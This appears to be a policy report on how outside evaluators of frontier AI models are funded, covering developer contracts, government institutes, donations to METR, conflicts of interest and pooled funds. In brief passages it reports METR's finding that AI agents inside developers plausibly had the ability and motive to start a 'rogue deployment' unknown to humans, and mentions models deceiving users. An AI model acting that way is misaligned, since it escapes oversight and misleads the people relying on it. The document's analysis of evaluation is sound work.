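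A longer contract can postpone the problem of renewal. If the developer agrees to pay for three years and can't cancel because of a finding, the evaluator can write its first two reports without risking the next year's income, but the pressure returns as the third year ends. The evaluation contract could not have dealt with Accenture's consulting business unless it required Accenture to give that business up, so Anthropic would have had to choose a different evaluator to avoid the problem.

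A developer chooses its evaluator before they sign a contract, so contract terms can't correct that choice. Suppose five evaluators are all honest but set different standards for what counts as a serious concern. Given the same models, they would report a serious concern in 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of cases. If evaluators were assigned at random, published reports would raise a serious concern in 30% of cases on average. If developers always picked the most lenient evaluator, that figure would be 10%, even though every evaluator reported honestly.

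Anthropic compares embedded evaluators with the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, and admits that the parallel is imperfect. The largest difference is that a bank can't choose its examiners or send them away.

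## Funding evaluation through government

Public institutes are the closest thing AI testing has to bank examiners, because developers neither choose nor pay them. In Britain and the United States, however, developers can refuse them access. The European Union has had the legal power to require access since August 2026, but it has only a small team to use that power.

### Three public evaluators compared

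UK AISI has the most money. The British government gave it £240 million in 2025, and its annual budget is about £66 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that works on measurement and technical standards. Its funding was $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the 2026 total at about $15 million, because the centre can also spend half of a two-year, $10 million loan from another government fund. NIST asked Congress for $27 million for CAISI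 in its fiscal 2027 budget request. In November, a month into that fiscal year, an Associated Press report carried in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) still gave the centre's funding as $10 million.

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission and is paid for from the Commission's budget, so its staff numbers are a better guide to what it can do than its funding. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in its evaluation unit. The Croatian news site tportal, citing Politico, reported 37 in *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*.

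| | UK AISI | US centre (CAISI) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest budget | About £66 million a year; £120 million more announced in October 2026 | $10 million in fiscal 2026, plus about $5 million from a loan; $27 million requested for fiscal 2027 | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Staff | More than three times the US centre's (July 2026) | Some of NIST's 93 AI posts; 34 more requested for fiscal 2027 | 36 or 37 in the unit for the most advanced models (July 2026) |
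| Compute | Priority use of public supercomputers (2025) | $1.8 million more requested for equipment of all kinds | Can test through the developer's own interface |
| Legal power to demand access | None (July 2026) | None; relies on voluntary agreements (November 2026) | Yes, since 2 August 2026, backed by fines |
| Publication | Publishes research; some findings appear in developers' system cards | Model reports stopped in June 2026; guidance continues | Had not named the developers it questioned (October 2026) |

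Computing is the hardest resource for a government evaluator to secure. UK AISI has described itself as having priority use of the government's supercomputers, but they can't run closed models. The US budget request has no separate line for computing, and the $1.8 million it includes for equipment is only three times the value of the credits that a thief took from METR in three weeks. A public evaluator can therefore depend on a developer for tokens even when it takes none of the developer's money.

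### What public money buys

Developers don't pay a government institute for evaluations, so it can't lose their business over a harsh finding. It can also pay for human comparison runs once and use the results for several models. These runs made up $120,000 of the $188,000 in the earlier example budget. Five developers who each commissioned that evaluation separately would spend $940,000 in total. An institute that timed people once and then tested all five models would spend $460,000.

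A test of whether a model helps to build a weapon works better if its author knows which steps have defeated real attackers. Governments keep much of that knowledge secret, so other evaluators can't buy it. UK AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of Britain's communications intelligence agency. The US centre, which had been renamed CAISSI by November 2026, is in a weaker position. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives it the lead only on unclassified evaluations, although it coordinates with the defence and energy departments and the intelligence agencies.

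Hiring staff is difficult even with public money. The highest salary among the 34 posts that NIST requested was $169,279, less than a third of what OpenAI offered its head of preparedness. NIST also assumed that the posts would provide the equivalent of only 25 full-time workers in the first year. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in July that evaluation experts could easily earn more in the private sector, and that he wanted the centre to attract talented people for "tours of duty". These recruits, like staff on secondment, might leave just as they became most useful.

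In its budget request, the centre aimed to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 with $27 million, or about $3.4 million per report. Without the increase, it aimed for four. Most of the money would go on building tests and on work that never appears in a report, so the figure isn't the price of an evaluation. Still, it suggests that a fund with a few million dollars could pay for individual evaluations but not for a permanent public institute.

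### Access by agreement and access by law

The British and American institutes test unreleased models because developers have agreed to let them. Transformer pointed out in July that frontier AI companies have no legal duty to listen to the US centre, and that UK AISI also lacks direct regulatory powers. In late November, NIST still described the centre's role as making voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators.

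Voluntary access has produced useful results. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found. But a developer that has shared every model so far can still refuse to share the next one, or share it only two days before launch. An institute that expects to ask for access again therefore has a reason to be tactful, even though it charges developers no fee.

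The word "voluntary" can also mislead when the government holds other powers. In 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block Mythos and Fable, so a developer might reasonably worry about the consequences of turning away the department's own testing centre. Yet the centre seems to have had little say in the decision. According to Transformer, its staff apparently tested the blocked model days before it went offline, but the outcome depended on a contest between officials and business leaders who had influence with the president.

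Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to request technical documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). A developer that refuses access to a model risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. For a developer with a turnover of €40 billion, 3% would be €1.2 billion. A company might accept a fine that large to protect a very profitable launch, but the Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the EU market, which would be harder for the company to accept.

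The AI Office sent its first binding requests for information on 29 August, within a month of gaining its new powers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026). One set covered safety and security, including developers' use of independent outside evaluations. If the answers are inadequate, the Office can evaluate the model under Article 92 of the AI Act. Article 92 also allows evaluations to investigate a systemic risk, and lets the Commission request access through the developer's interface or other technical means, including source code.

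These powers have limits. The Act applies to models that a company offers in the EU, so a developer could keep a model out of Europe, or use it only internally, and argue that the Commission has no right to see it. A legal order also can't make a developer's staff helpful. METR's researchers learned much at Anthropic and OpenAI by talking to staff, but staff who fear a fine may say only what their lawyers have approved. Legal access works best when evaluators already know what to ask for, which again requires experienced people.

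### How politics can reach a finding

In the earlier renewal model, a ministry could influence an evaluator by cutting its budget. It can also influence the evaluator more directly, because it employs the staff. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became head of the US centre. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His successor resigned after a few months, and by November the head of NIST was also acting as the centre's director.

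The centre's budget has been flat while its work has grown. In April, members of Congress asked for more support for NIST's AI work in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*, noting that the centre received $10 million of the $55 million NIST had for that work. A bill to establish the centre permanently in law would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs about $100 million, but withdrew an amendment to provide that amount. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows that the administration wanted to increase the centre's budget while cutting funding for NIST's laboratories as a whole from $844 million to $729 million. An evaluator that asks for more money every year while its parent agency shrinks has reason to avoid annoying the people who might provide that money.

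UK AISI's funding looks safer. The £240 million it received in 2025 would last more than three and a half years at £66 million a year, so a single report is unlikely to put next year's salaries at risk. The institute does have political ties, since its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. That probably helps its warnings reach the right people, but it also puts one of its leaders close to a government that may not want to publish all of them.

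#### New names and new tasks

Both institutes had "safety" in their names until 2025. In February of that year, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, removed bias and freedom of speech from the institute's focus, and signed an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services.

The US renamed its institute in June 2025. Commerce Department officials complained that censorship and regulation had been used in the name of national security, but they kept the centre's work on AI capabilities and risks (CDO Magazine, *AI Safety Institute Renamed as Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025). NIST (2025) described the renamed centre as industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government for testing and research.

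Besides testing models, the centre is now supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments, help ensure American dominance of international standards, and compare American models with those of rival countries. These duties give it a reason to judge Chinese models more strictly than American ones.

Nobody has shown that the centre has been lenient with American models. Its recent published assessments include two of Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. Both are open-weight, so outsiders can check the centre's results. They can't do that for an unreleased American model, so a lenient finding would be most likely to go unnoticed there.

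#### Governments as investors and customers

Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reported that the British Budget of October 2026 put £120 million into UK AISI and £140 million into a Sovereign AI Unit that backs promising British AI companies. The government therefore pays both to find faults in AI models and to help companies sell AI. These aims will rarely conflict over a particular company for now, because UK AISI mostly tests American models, but they could if the Sovereign AI Unit succeeds and Britain gains a frontier developer.

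A bigger conflict may come from free computing. The same package included £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative, and techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are to give the initiative up to £200 million in model credits and access. The full amount would nominally exceed the government's contribution. The initiative is separate from UK AISI, and its new laboratory will use AI to detect and track biological threats. Even so, ministers who receive that much from two companies may be less eager to publicise a damaging finding about either.

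Governments also buy AI. The US centre has an agreement to help the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for federal agencies, evaluate the AI it buys, according to a list of announcements from NIST. An evaluation is likely to be more reliable before a purchase than after it, because a department that is still choosing a model has good reason to want an honest test, while one that has already installed it won't welcome a finding that it is unsafe.

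#### Limits on publishing

In June 2026 the administration stopped the US centre from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer. By August members of Congress were asking why. The halt undermined the centre's budget request, in which the measure of success was the number of reports it published.

The Associated Press reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. That seems slightly too broad, because in the same month NIST announced new guidance from the centre on handling incidents during training and evaluation. The centre still publishes general advice, but no longer publishes its findings about particular models.

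Two anonymous former officials cited in the same report said that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics worry that officials could alter or tone down findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, because officials who read the centre's reports before deciding whether to act on them could also withhold them from everyone else.

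The EU AI Office is less exposed to a single government, but it faces pressure from abroad. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). A fine for withholding an AI model would almost certainly draw a similar response. Campaigners have urged the Commission to use its powers early so that it doesn't get used to being cautious.

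#### The institutes' defence

Supporters of the US centre say little of substance has changed. Obernolte, whose bill would protect it, said in January that it had "many of the same functions" under both administrations, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Transformer's sources also said testing and research were continuing as before. Kratsios has supported giving the centre a permanent legal basis and more resources.

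British ministers reject the idea that safety and growth compete. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) argues that stronger protection against AI risks gives investors confidence to build in Britain. techUK, which represents technology companies, had asked for more funding for UK AISI. UK AISI says its evaluations aren't comprehensive, so a minister can't fairly quote one as proof that a model is safe.

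An AI Office official told Soares that the office would keep up a "constructive dialogue" with developers while watching the market. Matthieu Delescluse, who runs the unit for advanced models, has said the Commission has ways to make companies use the best available evaluation methods.

The British argument is true in general, because secure hospitals and banks are good for growth, but it doesn't help much in a particular case. A report that embarrasses a company the week before it announces a large investment is still awkward for the minister who arranged the investment. The American defence is weaker, because continued testing can't reassure anyone who isn't allowed to see the results. However, the evidence against the US centre concerns its directors, budget and publications, and there is no public example of an official changing what its testers found.

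### Dividing the work between public and private evaluators

Even a well-protected institute can't test everything. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) looks for a way to divide the work by studying nine auditing systems in industries where failures can be serious. The systems cover aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, financial securities, large online platforms, and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors.

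They split an audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it, and then reason in three steps:

1. **How critical is the audit?** It is critical if the risks are uncertain, outsiders could suffer serious harm, checking the company's claims is expensive, or the evidence is sensitive. Critical audits need a public body or an auditor that a public body appoints.
2. **Who can do it efficiently?** This depends on who has, or could build, the staff, skills and access, and on how many audits there are. A large number of routine audits favours private firms.
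3. **Who fits both answers?** The same audit can involve several parties, with a public body judging evidence that someone else collected, for example.

At one end of the range is aviation, where public officials are heavily involved in all three parts of the audit. At the other end, for radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence and the public body checks the auditors. For AI, Stein and colleagues would have public bodies directly involved in tests that need deep access to a model or could reveal how to cause great harm. They would have private firms, under public oversight, do most audits of a company's management and security, along with simpler tests through a public interface.

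The logic fits the nine cases well because Stein and colleagues derived it from them. The cases describe how these industries divide the work but don't measure whether the division makes anyone safer. If nuclear regulators do too much themselves, or accounting regulators too little, applying the logic to AI would repeat those mistakes. It is most useful as a list of questions to ask before handing a test to a contractor.

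#### How many public staff?

Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body auditing AI in a large jurisdiction such as the US or the EU may need hundreds of staff. They scaled the number of people doing comparable work at US public bodies to the size of the US generative AI industry, estimated at $25 billion a year in 2024.

| Industry | Public auditing staff | Scaled to the AI industry |
|---|---|---|
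| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Power grid cybersecurity | Fewer than 30 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Securities, radio devices and accounting | 30 or fewer in each | Fewer than 30 in each |

The estimated number of auditors ranges from fewer than 30 to 2,000, depending on which industry AI most resembles. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that scaling by revenue is also questionable. If AI revenue quadrupled, the method would require four times as many auditors even if developers released no more models.

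Counting the tests gives a rough check on the staffing estimate. Stein and colleagues assume that examining one threat could take up to a dozen people. If five developers each release three major models a year, and an institute tests every model for four threats, it runs 60 tests a year. If each test occupies 12 people for a month, the institute needs 60 full-time testers, and if each takes two months it needs 120. Adding people to build new tests, run the computers, check company documents and handle legal work could bring the total to a couple of hundred, so "hundreds" seems about right for an institute that tests every major model itself.

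The AI Office's unit, with 36 staff, is well short of that. The Commission has singled out four threats from advanced models: loss of control, cyberattacks, mass manipulation, and chemical, biological or nuclear attacks. At a dozen people per threat, testing a single model for all four at once would take 48 people, and the unit could cover only three even if its staff did nothing else. The Office can also call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026), but panel members are advisers and not a full-time testing team.

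### A biological weapons test as an example

A government may want to test whether a new model could help someone with a biology degree produce a dangerous virus. By Stein and colleagues' reasoning, this test is critical on every criterion. Nobody knows how much help a model gives, the victims would be third parties, and a convincing answer may require expensive trials with people in a laboratory. The test questions could also guide an attacker. There are few frontier models, so a public body could manage the number of tests. That body should lead the work, with outside biologists it has appointed and vetted.

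*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr and colleagues, addresses the narrower question of who should write the test. It applies nine criteria in two steps to find evaluation developers who are both capable and suitable. The considerations include the skills and information required for the test and any conflict of interest.

Applied to the four options that the paper lists, these considerations might work out as follows for the virus test:

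| Who writes the test | Capable? | Suitable? |
|---|---|---|
| Government agency | Has the secret knowledge, but may lack people who can get the best out of a model | Yes, if it can protect the findings from politics |
| Contractor with the government | Yes, if its biologists have security clearance | Yes, unless it also works for the developer |
| Outside group with a grant | May have excellent biologists, but probably not the secret knowledge | Yes for the unclassified part |
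| The developer | Knows the model best | No, because it would be writing its own exam |

Both approaches lead to a government agency working with a contractor, and both still need the developer's help. The developer has to supply a version of the model without safeguards, and its engineers may know why the model performs badly on a particular task. They can help without seeing the test questions or deciding what counts as a pass.

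If the government keeps both the questions and the results secret, the public has to trust it as completely as it would otherwise have to trust the developer. A sensible compromise would be for a grant-funded group to write a second, unclassified test of general laboratory skills and publish the full results. If a model showed strong skills on the public test but the government announced that it had passed the secret safety test, outsiders would at least know to ask why.

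The evidence on whether a developer follows its own safety procedures is mostly documents, little of it would help an attacker, and methods for checking it exist in other industries. An accountancy or security firm could therefore do most of the work, while a public body checked the quality of that work.

### When governments pay outside evaluators

Governments that can't hire enough people can pay others to do the testing. The US centre's choice of Scale AI is one example. Its 2027 budget request would allow more of this, with about $5.9 million for research contracts, outside services and grants, compared with $5.1 million for pay and benefits. Outside evaluators would receive less than the full $5.9 million, because some of it would go on ordinary services.

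The centre can also collaborate without paying. It has a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit. Under this kind of agreement, a federal laboratory can share staff and equipment with a partner but can't give it money. This suits a partner that already has funding, but it doesn't help a small evaluator pay its salaries.

The AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, and the AI Office already buys help from Epoch AI and METR. METR's contract for technical assistance gives it some income that no developer controls. Public money can also make an evaluator reluctant to disagree with the government that pays it, but this contract is small enough that METR can disagree with the Commission without risking much of its income. METR still depends on developers for free tokens and access.

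A developer that gives METR access may wonder whether what METR sees will reach a regulator that can fine the developer. It could then show METR less, and the public would lose information that no legal request would have uncovered. METR could use separate teams for its work with developers and with the AI Office, but experienced evaluators are so few that this might keep its best people out of one of them. A simpler option would be for the contract to have METR help the AI Office design tests and interpret results, but bar it from sharing anything it learned inside a developer without that developer's permission, unless the law requires it.

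## Funding evaluation through donations

METR gets a small part of its income from a contract with the EU AI Office and nearly all the rest from donors, so it is a good case for studying how donations can help an evaluator and what problems they bring.

### Where METR's money comes from

METR's first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, the conference organisation. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the initiative raised about $38 million for Canary, a joint project with the research organisation RAND to develop and use tests for dangerous capabilities. About $17 million of this was for work at METR.

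METR now thanks a much longer list of supporters, without giving amounts.

| Source | Some of those METR names | What an outsider still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations | Sijbrandij, Packard, Schmidt Sciences, Pew Charitable Trusts | Whether they own shares in AI companies |
| Individuals | People from the trading firm Jane Street, Dylan Field, Geoff Ralston | How much each gave |
| Pooled funds and grant advisers | Longview Philanthropy, Effektiv Spenden, Survival and Flourishing Fund | Whose money it was originally |
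| Public bodies | UK AISI, EU AI Office | How much METR depends on them |

In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. CNBC (2026) compares this with $13.6 million in contributions for all of 2024, a figure from METR's tax filing. METR's funding has grown, but donors may pay their commitments over several years. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* doubles the $71 million to get "annualized" commitments of $142 million, which assumes that METR will raise as much every six months. The doubled figure is a poor guide to what METR can spend in a year.

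METR's running costs are a better guide. METR said in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its three main lines of work (capabilities, risk assessment and monitoring) could use about $5 million in 2026. At $15 million a year, $71 million would last nearly five years. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. At the $375,000 a person assumed earlier, a staff of 50 would cost about $19 million a year, and the money would last a little under four years. If that staff doubled, the money would last less than two years.

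### Who may give

METR takes no money from AI companies, although it uses their free tokens. It also "cannot accept donations made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". The phrase "at the direction of" rules out an employee giving through a donor-advised fund, a charitable account that makes the grants its donor recommends.

METR used to be less strict. Beth Barnes wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, except senior decision-makers, as long as employees' gifts made up less than half of its funding. In a year with $13.6 million in contributions, that limit would have allowed almost $6.8 million from people whose employers METR was testing. Barnes listed this openness as an example of METR's conflicting incentives.

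METR's present rule on donations depends on where donors work, not on what they own. A junior employee with $50,000 of shares can't give METR $100, but an investor with $20 million of shares in the same company could give $1 million, even though the investor has far more to lose from a damaging report. METR may have based the rule on employment because it is much easier to check than share ownership, but most of the recent criticism concerns donors the rule allows.

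### What donated money allows

Donations let an evaluator study questions that no client would pay to have answered. METR ran a randomised trial of AI tools with experienced open-source programmers and found that the programmers systematically overestimate how much the tools help them. A company that sells a coding tool has little reason to commission that study. The result is also slightly awkward for donors who give because they think AI is advancing dangerously fast. The study is some evidence against the idea that donors will pay only for alarming results, though one study can't show that they never influence METR.

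Other METR findings have been unwelcome to the companies. In a pilot study of AI agents inside four developers, METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", running on their own without any human knowing (*Progress Report*, 2026). METR could publish this without putting a fee at risk, though it still needed the companies to give it access.

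An evaluator with its own money can also turn down fees that would look bad. METR took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face attack, according to CNBC. So it could have quit a badly run investigation without losing a contract.

A donation's terms determine how freely the evaluator can use it. Donations to METR through the website every.org are unrestricted, so METR can spend them as it likes. A grant for one named project gives the donor a say in what the evaluator studies, even if the donor never asks to see a draft.

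### Short grants, few donors and larger rivals

Many grants last only about a year, which makes hiring difficult. Suppose an evaluator wins a one-year grant to hire a researcher, takes four months to find her and must apply for renewal three months before the money runs out. She will have worked for only five months when the donor starts to judge the results. The evaluator also has to find someone willing to take a job that could end with the grant, possibly over a permanent one at an AI developer.

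Grants can also stop suddenly. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022 ended a large source of money for AI safety. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article, gives Redwood Research as a more recent example, reporting that its income fell to almost nothing in 2024 while it kept paying its researchers. The article's figures may be wrong, since it elsewhere uses the same total for one grant-maker's AI safety grants and for all of its grants, which can't both be right. Even if the Redwood figure is correct, it may not mean that grants stopped, because American charities often record a grant lasting several years as income in the year the donor promises it. For the same reason, METR's accounts could show very high income in 2026 and low income in 2027 even if every donor stayed.

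A wide base of small donors would make METR less dependent on foundations. If a thousand people each gave $1,000, no single donor could withdraw more than $1,000 of the $1 million total. A commenter replying to Barnes's appeal for donations praised METR's work but doubted that it was the best choice for individuals. Many grant-makers can fund only ordinary charities, or mainly fund them, so a private person's money may do more good at a group that does political work. This is sensible advice for one donor, but if all individual donors followed it, METR would depend more on foundations.

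Donors also have much less money than the industry. The amount METR raised in its best six months equals about four months of what Anthropic expects to invest in its work with Accenture. Evaluators that sell a product can also raise money from investors. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests how well models do industry-specific tasks, announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026.

### Donors with a stake in Anthropic

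When Dario Amodei suggested METR as an embedded evaluator in September 2026, critics began to trace its connections with Anthropic, some of them personal. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) explains that METR began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), run by the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano, and became a separate organisation in 2023. Arvinte's *„Altruismul Eficient”, ideologia „Woke” și schemele șefilor AI* (2026) relays a New York Post report that Christiano was once Amodei's flatmate and was among the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance. He is married to Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR. Arvinte's article is openly hostile to METR, but these are factual claims that METR could correct if they were wrong.

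Infobae names David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, among METR's critics. According to Arvinte's summary, Sacks responded to Amodei's proposal by demanding that people stop pretending the motive is purely altruistic. A year earlier, he had similarly written that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture is when a company bends regulation to its own advantage. If Sacks is right about Anthropic, an evaluator that has the same fears and friends would be useful to the company.

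A critic quoted by Michigan Public (2025) accused Sacks himself of a conflict of interest, calling the ethics waivers for his government work a "sham" meant to let him profit from his position. That is a reason to check his claims about METR, but it doesn't make them wrong.

The most detailed accusation about money comes from Kevin Bass, a Substack author, who claims that METR ultimately relies on Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who invested in Anthropic. Moskovitz funds Good Ventures, the foundation that is the founding partner of Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Protos reported the claim without vouching for it and described some of the public records, which support parts of the claim better than others.

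| Part of the claim | Evidence for it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz's Anthropic shares fund charity | He says they are all in "our foundation" | Which legal entity holds them |
| Good Ventures owns the shares | Its latest tax filing reports $10.1 billion in assets | The filing groups private investments together and doesn't name Anthropic |
| The money supports METR | Open Philanthropy reportedly funded ARC in 2022, when METR was part of it | METR's list names neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving |
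| The money supports alarming journalism | Coefficient Giving's records show $3.7 million for the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Proof that donors control the reporting, which Tarbell denies |

The gap in the third row doesn't completely rule out the claim that METR relies on Moskovitz, because METR's list of funders ends with "many others" and includes pooled funds whose donors it doesn't name. But these records fall well short of supporting that claim.

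If the connection did exist, the sums would be large. Forbes put the donated holding at no more than 0.8% of Anthropic, according to Protos, which would be worth up to $7.7 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. A report that lowered Anthropic's value by 1% would then cost the foundation as much as $77 million, more than METR raised in six months. Moskovitz replies that he gets "no personal benefit" from the shares. This answers the charge that he is enriching himself, but his foundation would still have less to give away if Anthropic lost value. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, says the shares did not literally go to his organisation.

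Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is a more direct link between Anthropic and the funding of evaluators. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that he led an early investment round in Anthropic and backs the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recommendations METR acknowledges in its list of donors. He is also said to be the main funder of SaferAI, which scores companies on their safety practices. SaferAI consistently ranks Anthropic first but has repeatedly lowered its score, so his funding doesn't seem to have made SaferAI lenient towards Anthropic.

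Such connections will probably become more common. The same article reports that Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away most of their wealth. METR couldn't take their money directly, but if they gave it to a foundation and let its staff choose the grants, METR's rule would not clearly stop METR from accepting one.

#### METR's reply

METR says that it "strives to be supported by broad and independent funders". It also promises to disclose, in its reports on companies, any conflicts of interest it has not been able to mitigate.

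METR has kept that promise at least once. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes its disclosure that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that METR works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges praises METR's candour but still concludes that it can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. Gyges has a good point here, because disclosing a friendship warns readers about it but doesn't make the evaluator more independent. Two of Gyges's other objections, that METR is too small and that Anthropic can withdraw its access, would apply whoever paid.

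METR has found weaknesses in Anthropic's own monitoring systems, which its defenders can cite as evidence of its independence. Critics can reply that alarming findings also help Anthropic, by making its models look powerful and by building support for rules that hurt its rivals. But no report could count in METR's favour if critics treat mild reports as proof of bias and harsh ones as marketing for Anthropic.

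A fairer test would compare METR with an evaluator that has different donors and no friends at Anthropic, giving both the same access to assess Anthropic and OpenAI. The critics would have real evidence if METR were milder on Anthropic alone, since being milder on both companies might only reflect a different standard. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. Until then, METR could help by listing what each large donor gave and asking those donors to declare their shares in AI companies.

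### When evaluators and campaigners share a donor

A donor can create a conflict of interest even without owning shares. Anton Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, points out that many prominent evaluators have the same funders as policy groups that campaign for evaluation. Suppose a foundation gives $2 million to an evaluator and $1 million to a group that wants compulsory testing. If the group succeeds, the evaluator may gain $10 million of new work. The campaigners may be sincere, but they are in effect lobbying for the income of an organisation that shares their funder.

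Leicht expected opponents of regulation to use these connections in their attacks, and they have started to. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) makes a similar accusation about organisations that warn of the dangers of AI. The connections are easy to find because only a small number of funders support the evaluations in system cards.

Leicht also worries about which tests get attention. The news that a model *can* deceive its users makes almost as good a headline if it happens 1% of the time as if it happens half the time. Careful work on how often a model misbehaves therefore gets less notice than a frightening demonstration. Leicht mainly blames the media and the developers, but an evaluator that has to impress donors every year also has a reason to prefer the demonstration.

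Leicht proposes making evaluators more like ordinary businesses, with less attachment to a cause. Government institutes and civil society groups with no stake in the evaluation industry would decide what to test and hire evaluators to run the tests. This would separate the people who do evaluations from those who want to make others buy them. But the civil society groups would still need donors, and a profit motive can cause the same suspicion. Leicht's own example is Dan Hendrycks, who helped draft SB-1047, a Californian AI safety bill, while involved in Gray Swan, a for-profit evaluation company. Hendrycks eventually resolved the conflict, but Leicht thinks the bill had already lost political support because of it. A business would also struggle to pay for work like METR's trial with programmers, which had no obvious customer.

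Complete separation may not be desirable. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate in September 2026 about the Hugging Face attack and how to anticipate similar incidents. Senators had good reason to want advice from an organisation that had investigated the attack. An evaluator can explain what it found and which tests would have caught the problem sooner, and leave others to argue that the law should require those tests.

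## Pooled funds and laws that separate paying from choosing

Donations allow METR to refuse developers' fees, but donors have far less money than developers do. A pooled fund would collect money from several developers and use it to pay evaluators, so the industry would pay for testing without any company choosing who tests its models. Nobody has yet set up a compulsory fund of this kind for AI. The laws that US states passed in 2026 still let developers hire their own evaluators.

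### From the fee to the finding

Kalkar and colleagues published the most detailed design in November 2026. Two of its four authors work at Humane Intelligence, an evaluation company that could bid for the fund's money. Koivula and Tlaie proposed a simpler AI Assessment Fund in July 2025.

Under the November design, a law would require each developer to pay a fee in advance and let the fund pursue those that didn't. A careless developer could no longer save money by not hiring an evaluator, and a developer that disliked a finding couldn't withhold the final instalment. The fee would depend on the expected work, given factors such as how many model families a developer has, how much it changes them and how hard they are to assess. Koivula and Tlaie would instead ask each company for about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million by their estimate.

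Developers could game either formula. A fee based on workload gives them a reason to describe a new model as a small update. A fee based on capital spending would be low for a developer that rents its computers from a cloud company, and developers that own data centres could argue about which ones count. Developers could also contest the fee in court while evaluators wait to be paid. To cover payment gaps like this, Kalkar and colleagues want the law to require reserves and to set rules in advance for refunds and insolvency.

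A separate administrator would hold the money, and neither developers nor evaluators would help govern it. A public body would approve its budget and fees. The administrator would pay evaluators in stages, for example when they finish collecting data and when they submit the final report, without ever seeing the findings. An evaluator's pay would not depend on how harsh its report was or how many faults it found, so it would have less reason to exaggerate.

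Quality reviews could undermine this protection. Kalkar and colleagues would house the administrator within the body that licenses evaluators, though with its own governance, and would let that body's quality reviews influence who gets future work. An official who disliked alarming reports could reduce an evaluator's income by marking its work as deficient, without interfering with the fund.

The administrator would also choose the evaluator. Candidates would submit evaluation plans as bids, and a committee would reject any that were technically inadequate or insecure before comparing the costs of the rest. It would then use rotation or open competition to spread the work. A developer could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but couldn't pick a replacement.

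Assignment prevents developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator. In the earlier example of five honest evaluators, random assignment led to a serious concern in 30% of cases. If a developer removed the two strictest by objecting to them, that figure would drop to 20%. The committee must therefore reject weak objections, which is hard in a field where nearly everyone has some connection to a developer.

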